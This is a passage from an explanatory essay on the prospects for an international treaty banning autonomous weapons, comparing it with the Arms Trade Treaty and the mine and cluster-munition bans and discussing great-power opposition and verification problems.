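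Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states, but the Assembly can adopt a treaty and open it for signature. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a negotiating conference, and within a week the Assembly adopted the text by 154 votes to 3. The United States voted in favour but never ratified the treaty. Russia and China abstained, but China joined in 2020, so a major power can change its mind about a treaty that others wrote.

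The prospects for a treaty on autonomous weapons look worse than they did for the arms trade treaty, because three minor military powers blocked that text, while the United States and Russia are the obstacle to this one. In 2025 both also voted against a resolution on military AI that mainly proposed a three-day exchange of views. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that Washington saw it as the start of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. A treaty adopted by the General Assembly would have the legitimacy of a large majority, but it would begin without two of the governments whose weapons prompted it.

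Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the United Nations, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In both cases the CCW had failed to produce a ban. Willing states can write a stronger text this way because they do not need to satisfy the United States or Russia, but neither of those countries nor China has joined either treaty.

The mine ban still changed what many armies do. Its members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and the United States, which never joined, largely stopped using them for years. But Russia has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. Members of a ban on autonomous weapons would also be tempted to leave if an enemy outside it used drones that jamming could not stop.

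Such a ban would also be harder to check. Inspectors can count mines and watch soldiers destroy them, but a software update can turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one overnight. If the major military powers did not join, members would have no treaty right to inspect the most advanced systems. Members that belong to NATO would also have to work out how to fight beside American units that follow different rules. Treaty members could still refuse to make or buy such weapons and stop their own companies from supplying the weapons or their parts, especially the chips and cameras that drone makers buy abroad.
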